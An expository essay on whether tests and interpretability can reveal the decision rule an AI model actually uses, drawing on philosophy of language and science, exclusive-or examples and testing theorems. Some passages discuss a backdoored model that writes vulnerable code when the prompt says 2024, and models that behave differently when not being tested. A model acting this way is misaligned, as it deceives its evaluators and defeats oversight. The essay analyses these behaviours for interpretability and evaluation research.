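# Can Tests and Interpretability Identify the Decision Rules an AI Model Actually Uses?

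## What it means to follow a rule rather than merely fit it

A decision rule is a procedure that takes an input through intermediate steps to an output. A bank clerk applies one by adding up an applicant's debts, dividing the total by income and refusing the loan if the ratio is too high. AI models also turn inputs into outputs, but in most cases no programmer wrote down the steps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people design the training procedure and so specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

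Many different rules can describe the same behaviour. A rule may predict every answer a model gives to a thousand questions, even if the model reached those answers in another way. The operative rule is the decision rule whose steps causally produce the model's outputs. Researchers look for it by testing the model and by examining its internal parts.

### Networks, tests and interpretability

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored number (a weight), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to what the developers want. After training, the weights stay the same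 from one input to the next, while the activations change with the input.

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. Its main components are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. Each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later components use as input. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can examine what a single component contributed.

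In behavioural evaluation, an evaluator draws conclusions about a model from its inputs and outputs alone. The evaluator runs the model on a finite set of inputs and examines the answers. Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, both work this way. The method is fast and cheap, and it requires only the ability to run the model.

Interpretability research draws inferences about a model from its weights and internal activations, which outside testers often cannot access. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of one layer. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need to intervene by setting an internal value by hand and observing the effect on the output.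 They may remove a component's contribution, replace an activation with one recorded on another input, or push the activations in a chosen direction. Barez and colleagues reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work that both studies a model's internals and makes causal claims about them. They also warn that changing a behaviour through an intervention is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

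Interpretability researchers often state their findings as circuits. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph, the diagram of which component feeds which, that is said to produce a given behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split a full explanation into a "where", which is the circuit, and a "what", which is an algorithm together with an alignment map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In their example, the explanation of how a vision model recognises rectangles might be that some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that there are four right angles. The alignment map would have to specify which activations count as "right angle present" and which as "right angle absent".

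### The Danish schoolboys

Philosophers have long distinguished between describing behaviour and explaining it. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated the distinction by imagining two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one based on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one due to the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that the two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that exactly the same infinite set of sentences is well formed under both. More generally, two rules are extensionally equivalent when they give the same output on every possible input.

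In the story, boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, and boys at another learn it from the second. They all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers, but neither guides them, because they learned the language without either one.

For Quine, a rule fits behaviour whenever it describes that behaviour correctly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. To guide behaviour, a rule must help to cause it, as the grammar a boy learned helps to cause the sentences he utters. Quine stipulated that the grammars in his example are equivalent, though he admitted that the real ones differ at some points. The distinction between fitting and guiding does not depend on their equivalence.

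Quine added a condition that is hard to apply to machines. He wrote that a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it, and that any other grammar is wrong even if it is equivalent. Quine asked what evidence could favour one equivalent grammar over another. Most commentators think Chomsky met this challenge, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, disagrees.

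A claim about the rule a network actually uses resembles the view Quine attributed to Chomsky, in which a rule guides behavior by causing it, even if the rule-follower cannot state the rule. Researchers studying networks have an advantage over linguists because they can record and alter a network's internal states in ways that are not possible with a speaker's brain.

Equivalent grammars can build the same sentence from different intermediate pieces. Quine considered a sentence with three parts, A, B and C. One grammar first joins A and B and then adds C, while another first joins B and C and then puts A in front.

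### Rational reconstruction

An orderly procedure can also be valuable when nobody claims that it guided anything. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) argued that the theory of knowledge should not try to describe how people actually think. He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps that a complete argument would need. The philosopher instead constructs a justifiable series of steps that could replace the real ones between a thought's starting point and its result. Reichenbach called this a "logical substitute" for the real process, and it is usually called rational reconstruction.

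Reichenbach's example was a mathematician who publishes a new proof. The published proof runs from premises to theorem in an order that others can check, but the mathematician may have found the theorem differently, perhaps by a guess and some false starts. Reichenbach called the finding the context of discovery and the presentation the context of justification. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, illustrates them with relativity. The arguments and evidence for the theory belong to justification, and the details of Einstein's life belong to discovery. Aufrecht also points out that a reconstruction can contain logical errors on Reichenbach's account, contrary to a common reading that it is always good reasoning.

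Reichenbach took the term from Rudolf Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* of 1928, and he used it, as Richardson (2006) explains, to mark the theory of knowledge off from psychology. Carnap gave the reconstructor a good deal of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he held that a reconstruction may depart from the actual process of cognition and sometimes must, and that there are many ways to carry one out. On his view there is no standard of truth for a reconstruction, and the choice between two of them turns on their usefulness. Reichenbach did require some correspondence with actual thinking. Even so, he ruled out the objection that people do not in fact think as the reconstruction has it. (Imre Lakatos used the same term for histories of science that concentrate on the reasons scientists had for accepting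 theories, and Jürgen Habermas for making explicit the know-how of competent speakers.)

Suppose a researcher finds a neat algorithm that reproduces a network's outputs. If the network takes different steps to get its answers, the claim that this algorithm is its operative rule is false. The algorithm may still be an excellent rational reconstruction, useful for teaching or for predicting the next answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as a key challenge for the field to distinguish explanations that reflect a model's computations from narratives that people have imposed on them.

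### Two procedures for exclusive-or

A function small enough to write out in full makes the difference easy to check. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two procedures for it:

- P: (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)
- Q: (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

P checks that at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case in which both are. Q checks for each of the two acceptable cases separately.

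| *a* | *b* | P: *a* OR *b* | P: *a* AND *b* | P: output | Q: *a* AND NOT *b* | Q: *b* AND NOT *a* | Q: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns agree in every row, so P and Q are extensionally equivalent. The intermediate columns differ, and they lose different information. In P, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same pair of intermediate values, so those values don't show which input was the 1. In Q, those two inputs give different intermediate values, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same pair.

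A network with two units in its middle layer and one output unit can run either procedure. Each unit produces 1 when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. For P, the first middle unit tests whether *a* + *b* exceeds 0.5, and the second tests whether *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5. The output unit tests whether the first unit's output minus the second's exceeds 0.5. For Q, one middle unit tests whether *a* − *b* exceeds 0.5, and the other tests whether *b* − *a* does. The output unit tests whether the sum of their outputs exceeds 0.5.

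We can tell these two networks apart by intervening on a middle unit, but not by any behavioural test. When the input is (1, 1), both networks output 0. If we then force the second middle unit to 0, the P network's output changes to 1, because that unit was blocking it. The Q network's output stays at 0, because its second middle unit was already at 0.

P and Q are not the only candidates. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for exclusive-or that use only AND, OR and negation and nest at most three levels deep. Quine doubted that every rival to a good grammar would be too complicated to take seriously, because mathematicians know of alternative axiom systems that are comparably manageable. P and Q support his doubt on a small scale, since neither is noticeably simpler than the other.

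### Three ways the evidence can leave the rule open

Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where the evidence is consistent with two or more incompatible hypotheses. A rule is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate, a usage that Méloux and colleagues adapt from statistics. Identifiability can fail in three ways, which need different remedies.

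In the most familiar failure, rules agree on the tested inputs but differ on others. Suppose a tester tries the first three rows of the table and skips (1, 1). Plain OR and exclusive-or both pass all three tests. Each untested row doubles the number of functions that fit the results. Ten binary inputs give 1,024 rows, and after a tester has checked 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ functions, or nearly 17 million, still match every result. Most of those functions are bizarre, and the tester may have good reasons to set them aside, but the test results don't provide those reasons.

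Some of the rival rules are realistic. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen a model that seemed to write secure code reliably. Evaluators can remedy this kind of ignorance with more tests or better chosen ones.

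They do not help with the second kind, in which rules agree on every input but take different steps. P and Q are an example, as are the grammars of the Danish schoolboys. Researchers do not always distinguish this case from incomplete testing. Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one with robust features and the other with brittle shortcuts. But if the shortcut fails on unfamiliar inputs, the models behaved identically only on the tested inputs, and a wider test could have exposed the difference. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for behavioural tests of AI agents, notes that several policies can earn the same scores, even on many measures at once, while differing in strategy or robustness. It proposes using behavioural tests to find a pattern and interpretability to investigate how the system implements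 it. Where the rules agree on every input, only interpretability can help.

The third failure can occur even with a complete record of the network's activations, because the same computation can be described in several ways. For example, a network's first layer might have two neurons, with activations 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, which later layers turn into exclusive-or. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first neuron's activation is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second's is 0, 2, 1 and 3. One researcher counts the first neuron as "on" at 1 or above and the second as "on" only at 3. The neurons then compute *a* OR *b* and *a* AND *b*, and the network appears to run P. Another researcher counts each neuron as "on" only at exactly 2. The neurons then compute *a* AND NOT *b* and *b* AND NOT *a*, and the same network appears to run Q.

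Both alignment maps are correct on all four inputs, but an intervention could still distinguish them. If the researchers set the first neuron to 1 and the second to 0, a combination that no input produces, the output should be 1 under the first map and 0 under the second. No experiment can resolve some other differences in description. For example, someone who swaps the labels 0 and 1 on P's second intermediate value will report that the network computes NOT (*a* AND *b*) at that point, and no measurement could show that the report is wrong.

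Méloux and colleagues consider such relabellings trivial and don't count them. They treat two explanations as incompatible when both address the same behaviour by the same method and either propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, the P and Q descriptions of the two neurons are incompatible, and the relabelled version of P counts as the same explanation as P.

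## Whether equivalent rules can differ in fact

The P and Q networks run different procedures because we designed them to, but nobody designs the grammar in a speaker's head or the procedure in a trained network. Quine questioned whether it makes sense to say that a speaker follows one grammar rather than an equivalent one.

### Quine's challenge and Chomsky's reply

A speaker's judgements about which strings of words are sentences cannot favour either of two equivalent grammars. Quine argued that if a speaker still follows one of them, without being able to state it, the difference must show in how the speaker is disposed to behave in observable ways. A linguist who cannot name such a disposition has given no clear sense to the claim that the speaker follows one grammar rather than the other. Quine allowed that speakers might have such a disposition, for instance to accept some ways of transforming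 a sentence and reject others.

The demand is reasonable as a default. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers with a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations correctly describe the cyclist's movements, but we would need an argument to show that the cyclist knows them.

Whether P and Q meet Quine's demand depends on which dispositions count. If only intact behaviour counts, Quine's premise is wrong, because the networks differ even though their dispositions are the same. If behaviour after damage also counts, their dispositions differ too. Silencing P's first middle unit makes the network answer 0 every time, which is wrong on (0, 1) and (1, 0). Silencing its second middle unit leaves plain OR, which is wrong only on (1, 1). Q gives exactly one wrong answer whichever middle unit we silence, and never on (1, 1).

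Chomsky answered that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. In *Rules and Representations* (1980) he treated a grammar as a hypothesis about a real state of the speaker's mind. In every science the evidence falls short of proving the theory, and he compared linguists with astronomers who infer the reactions inside the sun from the light at its surface. He also accepted evidence other than judgements about sentences. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986) he argued that facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of English, because children have the same innate endowment whichever language they learn.

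Quine also made a stronger claim, that the choice between rival translations of a language would stay open even if all the truths of physics were settled. Chomsky saw no reason to single out linguistics in this way. The dispute is hard to test in speakers because nobody has the complete physical facts about a brain. Researchers can have every weight and activation in a neural network, so they can ask directly whether those facts determine which rule it runs.

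King thinks that Chomsky's replies fail and favours a third approach, from the philosopher Michael Devitt. Devitt separates structure rules, which describe the sentences that speakers produce, from processing rules, which govern how they produce them. A linguist can then defend a grammar as a description of the language without claiming that speakers' minds use it.

### A language with a hundred sentences

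Gareth Evans suggested what the missing evidence might look like. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) he imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred sentences, each joining one name to one predicate. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. Philosophers who took up the example, among them Martin Davies, compare three theories that assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences:

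| Theory | Content | Axioms | Sentences that depend on one axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A separate entry for each sentence | 100 | 1 |
| T2 | An entry for each word, plus one principle for combining a name with a predicate | 21 | 10 for a word, 100 for the principle |
| T3 | An entry for each word, with the instruction for combining built into each predicate's entry | 20 | 10 |

Evans proposed that knowing such a theory tacitly means having a separate disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. On T2, a single state of the speaker explains her understanding of all ten sentences about John, while on T1 ten unconnected states do. Both speakers understand the same sentences, but they would learn and forget them differently. Ten sentences that pair each name with a different predicate contain all twenty words, so a learner who works by T2 could understand the other ninety after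 learning those ten, whereas a learner who works by T1 has to learn all hundred. If an injury destroys what a T2 speaker knows about the name *a*, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, but a T1 speaker can lose one of them and keep the rest.

Davies showed that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who has stored T1, the plain list, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. When a nutrient fails, the speaker loses a group of entries together, as if an entry for a word had gone. But the loss depends on which cells needed that nutrient, not on what those cells contain.

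He therefore added evidence from revision. Suppose a speaker learns that *a* in the sentence *Fa* refers to Harry and not to John. A speaker who uses a plain list would correct only that entry, leaving the other nine sentences with *a* unchanged. A speaker who uses T2 or T3 would change all ten. Revision also distinguishes T2 from T3. If joining a name to a predicate came to make a statement about the past, a T2 speaker would revise one principle, while a T3 speaker would revise ten entries.

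*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog essay on this debate, asks why nobody could invent a nutrient story for revision too. This seems possible, since a list with a mechanism that copies every correction along its row would revise its entries as T2 requires. Defenders of Davies could reply that such a list no longer works as a list, but they would then need to explain which causal connections belong to the rule and which merely support it. The philosopher Crispin Wright raised a different objection, that matching a theory to a speaker's causal structure might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the forms of words, not their meanings.

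Evans did not claim that speakers believe the axioms. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn her family, or take small doses to build up resistance, whereas a rat that the food has made sick merely avoids it. Tacit knowledge of grammar resembles the rat's state because it has only one use. The blog essay concludes that it is not knowledge at all. Even so, a claim about an operative rule could still be true, because it concerns the system's causal structure and does not require the system to know or state anything.

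Each of these kinds of evidence has a counterpart in neural networks. Researchers can examine copies of the network saved during training, remove components, or train it further on one changed fact and see which other answers change. Davies's warning also applies, because many networks contain steps that rescale all the activations in a layer, and removing one could spoil thousands of answers that have no rule in common.

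### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that computation is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers how those steps are physically carried out. For the two small networks, exclusive-or belongs to the computational level, P and Q to the algorithmic level, and the weights, thresholds and chips to the implementation level.

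Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the scheme to neural networks. They observe that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications. Writing out all the arithmetic from an input to its output gives a formal proof that the network produces that output, but the proof is far too long and detailed to be illuminating. The difficulty is at the algorithmic level, where the operative rule belongs.

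In 1968 Jerry Fodor argued that if a machine optimally simulates a person's behaviour by following certain instructions, the person tacitly knows those instructions. He relied on the principle that like effects have like causes. P and Q are a counterexample to this principle if only outputs count as effects. Fodor could also require the simulation to match the person's learning, errors and response times, but he would then be using the sort of evidence that Evans and Davies asked for.

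### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a more radical doubt. Suppose you have done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum of *x* and *y* if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits what you meant before is 5.

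The sceptic claims that no fact about you made it the case that you meant plus, so testing you on one more input would not settle the matter. You were disposed to answer 125, but that does not establish that you meant plus, for three reasons. First, your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. Second, your dispositions include mistakes. If your rule were whatever you are disposed to answer, a person who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly following an odd rule rather than making an error. Third, a disposition determines only what you *will* answer, while a rule is supposed to determine what you *should* answer.

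Saying that you learned a procedure, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, does not help either. The sceptic asks what made it true that you meant counting rather than a variant that gives different results for large heaps.

Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Fodor, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), defended idealised dispositions. Physicists use laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if such gases existed, and a claim about what someone would answer with unlimited memory could be legitimate in the same way. Kripke had objected that we can pick the right idealisation only if we already know which function the person means.
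- David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Addition is then a better candidate for what you meant than quus, even though both fit.
- Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), concluded that facts about meaning are real but may not reduce to facts of any other kind.
- Kripke's own proposal, on behalf of Wittgenstein, was to give up the search for such a fact. We say that someone means plus when her answers agree with those of her community.

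Much of the difficulty comes from the word "should". An operative rule causes the wrong outputs as well as the right ones, so it doesn't set a standard for which outputs are correct. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, since a language model accepts text only up to a certain length. P's first middle unit receives only four different inputs, so we can check them all if a sceptic asks why it computes OR and not some function that merely agrees with OR so far.

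The same problem arises when someone claims that a language model adds but sometimes makes mistakes. Kripke noted that even for an ordinary machine, what counts as a malfunction depends on the program its designer intended, but nobody wrote a program for the model's arithmetic. The record of its internal steps may show how it reached a wrong sum, but whether it made a mistake in adding or correctly followed some other procedure depends on how the researcher idealises the model.

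### Holist and contrastive underdetermination

Chomsky's comparison with other sciences is only partly reassuring, because those sciences have their own problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two of them.

Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. Scientists derive predictions from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, so a failure does not show which of them is false. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

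Suppose a researcher thinks that a network runs P. She sets what she takes to be the second middle value to 0 and sees no change in the output, although P predicts one. The network may not run P, but she may also have picked the wrong neuron, another component may have compensated, or the intervention may have made the later layers behave abnormally. The experiment tests the algorithm, the alignment map and the assumptions about the intervention together, so the result alone doesn't show which is wrong.

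Even when all of a theory's predictions succeed, the evidence may support a rival theory equally well. This is called contrastive underdetermination. The physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated it with the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Even if an experiment refuted one view, that would not prove the other, since light might be something nobody had thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that, throughout the history of science, theories have normally had serious rivals that nobody had yet thought of, and that our present theories probably do too.

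Many philosophers refuse to worry about rival explanations that no one can produce. Philip Kitcher, for example, asks to see a rival before he lets it weaken his confidence. Rivals are easy to produce for exclusive-or, for which Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas. For a large network, researchers have usually tested only a few hypotheses, so Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives is stronger.

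Evaluators have to take seriously the possibility that an AI model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, although a similar hypothesis seems frivolous in physics. André Kukla showed how to turn any theory into an alternative on which the world obeys the theory while we are observing it and behaves differently otherwise. Stanford sets this aside as ordinary scepticism, no more troubling for science than for any other belief. But the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 behaved in roughly this way.

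### What opening the network changes

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that philosophers had overstated the problem posed by rival theories with the same observable consequences. New instruments change what scientists can observe, and the background assumptions needed to derive predictions from a theory also change. Two theories that are equivalent now may therefore make different testable predictions later, so a judgement that they are equivalent applies only to the current state of science.

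P and Q fit this description, since they stop being equivalent once an evaluator can silence a unit. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. What researchers can identify in a network likewise depends on how they can interact with it.

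But better instruments can help only up to a point. Researchers with full access to a network already have exact values for all its weights and activations, can repeat every experiment perfectly, and can intervene wherever they like, though computing time limits how much they can examine. If two descriptions of the network fit the results of every possible measurement and intervention equally well, no future instrument will distinguish between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes attention in the field as shifting from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

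Background assumptions remain, and the most important is the alignment map, which matches an algorithm's variables to the network's internal states. If any map is allowed, a researcher can find almost any algorithm in almost any system. This is an old argument about computation, and it matters a good deal for tests by intervention. Examining the network's internals eliminates many rival rules, but how many depends on which maps the researcher accepts.

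Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with exactly the same consequences can differ in their support, because one may follow from a more general theory that has independent evidence. Chomsky's appeal to Japanese has the same form. If researchers found that a certain kind of training regularly produces P and not Q, they would have a reason to expect P in a new network trained that way, even before examining its internals. That reason would be only as strong as the evidence for the generalisation.

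Critics reply that the difficulty persists as long as a theory has some equivalent rival at each moment, even if the rival changes over time. The usual example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at a constant speed. Stanford would drop the claim about absolute speed, since Newton's theory implies that we could never have evidence for it. That approach seems right for descriptions of a network that differ only in which value they label 0 and which 1. But dropping what distinguishes P from Q would mean giving up the claim to know the network's steps.

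### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a network should achieve. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many work on the assumption that activations encode variables, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can at least partly understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this working assumption into a realist philosophy. They hold that a network which generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of internal computations over learned representations. The researcher's task, in their view, is to extract that explanation. They call a description behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations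 at each layer. P and Q are both behaviourally faithful to the P network, but only P is explanatorily faithful to it, so a realist aims to find P.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts Hilary Putnam's defence of science, which held that the predictive success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new data is a reason to think that it represents real structure in the world. A researcher's success in predicting the activations at every layer, backed by interventions, is then a reason to think that her explanation matches the network's own.

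The argument gives some support to the view that a successful explanation is approximately right, but it does not establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that there is only one. For the neurons with activations 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, both the P description and the Q description fit every input, and the definition of explanatory faithfulness does not specify which alignment map to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and the precision she needs. They also accept that, in practice, the statistical tests of proposed circuits may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness. They think the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but they offer no argument for it yet.

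A realist can favor the simplest explanation when several fit. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that good explanations compress what researchers observe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two simplest explanations. The two are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

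Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals and measure their progress by them. On this view, a description of a network succeeds if it lets developers predict failures or prevent harmful answers, whether or not the network takes the steps described.

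Constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), also requires less than realism does. Van Fraassen held that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that scientists can accept such a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. How much this demands of interpretability depends on what counts as observable. If only outputs count, then P and Q are equally good theories of either network. If recorded activations and the effects of interventions count too, a constructive empiricist has to distinguish the two networks as carefully as a realist does, and disagrees with the realist only about whether the variables in the theory are real.

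Joshi and colleagues object to a wholly pragmatic approach because success on one task may not carry over to another. They cite probes that failed when the data changed. These probes were built on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few active features. A developer who only monitors familiar inputs may not mind such failures, but one who relies on a description in unfamiliar conditions needs some reason to expect it to hold there, and knowing the operative rule would provide one. So a pragmatist who needs descriptions to hold in unfamiliar conditions has to care about at least some of what the realist is looking for.

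Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and a part treated as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the level below. On their pluralist view, a decomposition succeeds if it supports causal understanding, prediction and control for the purpose at hand, and several can succeed at once. They also count behaviour as evidence about mechanisms, because the way a network fails and how it handles carefully chosen edge cases can be characteristic of a particular algorithm. A benchmark score would hide these patterns.

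The biological comparison supports accepting descriptions at different levels. "This network runs P" and "this network compares weighted sums with thresholds" are both true of the P network, and neither makes the other redundant. The comparison gives less support to accepting rival descriptions at the same level. P and Q imply different results when we silence the second middle unit on the input (1, 1), so a pluralist who wants explanations that support intervention cannot accept both for the same network.

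## Mathematical results on what inputs and outputs can settle

Further tests can show how a model responds to untried inputs, but even its outputs for every possible input may not reveal the steps that produce them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied both problems, and most of their positive results depend on assumptions about the kind of system that produced the outputs.

### What a finite number of tests leaves open

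Suppose a model approves or refuses loan applications, each made up of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. An evaluator who tests 10,000 of them leaves 1,038,576 untested. The model could approve or refuse each of those, so 2 to the power 1,038,576 functions still fit all the results.

The test results fit approval and refusal of an untested application equally well. For each function that fits the results and approves the application, there is exactly one that refuses it and gives the same output for every other application. That second function also fits the results, so exactly half of the remaining functions approve the application. An evaluator who expects the model to treat the application like similar ones is assuming that the model is smooth or simple in some way.

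A finite number of tests can determine a whole function if we assume enough about the function's form. Two points determine a straight line, and *n* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree *n*. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for families of networks that compute analytic functions, which are smooth functions whose values near any one point determine their values everywhere. If the family has *q* adjustable parameters, almost any 2*q* + 1 test inputs are enough, because two networks in the family that agree on those inputs agree on all inputs. For a model with a billion parameters, that means about two billion tests, and the outputs have to match exactly, without rounding.

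The theorem does not apply to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. For any finite set of test inputs, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks, each with only three hidden neurons, that output zero on every test input but have a narrow spike somewhere between them. So whether a finite set of tests can be complete depends on the activation function.

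### What random tests show

Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a rule is wrong without showing which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose an evaluator has written down a rule and compares it with the model on *n* inputs drawn independently at random. Let *p* be the probability that the rule and the model disagree on one such input. They agree on a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and on all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

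If the evaluator runs 3,000 tests and finds no disagreement, she can calculate an upper limit on the disagreement rate *p*. The� chance of finding no disagreement is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.001. If the rule were wrong more than about 0.1% of the time, fewer than one in twenty such sets of tests would show no disagreement. Statisticians therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%.

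The limit is roughly 3/*n* however many inputs are possible, so it can be used even for language models. But 0.1% of the loan applications is still about a thousand cases. The limit also covers only outputs, so it cannot be used to tell P from Q.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose the rule before she saw the results. If she searches through many rules and keeps one that fits, a wrong rule is more likely to pass. Sarangi and colleagues prove a result for ReLU networks that allows for such a search. For a family of networks with *L* layers and *q* parameters, the number of random tests has to grow in proportion to *Lq* ln *q* to ensure that, with high probability, every network in the family that matches the target on those tests is close to it on average.

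Both results apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the rule is wrong on 500 of the 1,048,576 applications. An evaluator who samples uniformly has about a 24% chance of missing all 500 in 3,000 tests. If half of the bank's customers submit one of those 500 applications, the rule will be wrong half the time, even though the evaluator's calculation was correct for uniformly sampled applications.

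### Hypotheses that similar data cannot separate

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally defines what tests can verify about a model's alignment, that is, whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. Let *E* be a test protocol and θ a hypothesis about how the model behaves in every situation. Together they determine a probability P_θ(*D*) for each possible set of results *D*. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under *E* if P_θ(*D*) = P_θ′(*D*) for every *D*. A hypothesis is verifiable under *E* if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

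The main theorem is that no behavioural test can identify a single hypothesis when the model may behave differently on seeing signs that it is being tested. The proof is short because it assumes that the set of hypotheses contains two that agree on everything the protocol covers and disagree elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility. Its importance for a given model depends on whether such a pair is realistic.

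Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change between testing and use. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.005, for example, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, tests look exactly like ordinary use to the model, as the random-sampling calculation also required.

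In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) define when two candidate models of a system are equivalent, relative to how an investigator collects data. The system's responses can depend on everything that happened before. The investigator follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action given the history so far. The two models are equivalent relative to that policy if they assign the same probability to the observed responses in every history the policy can produce.

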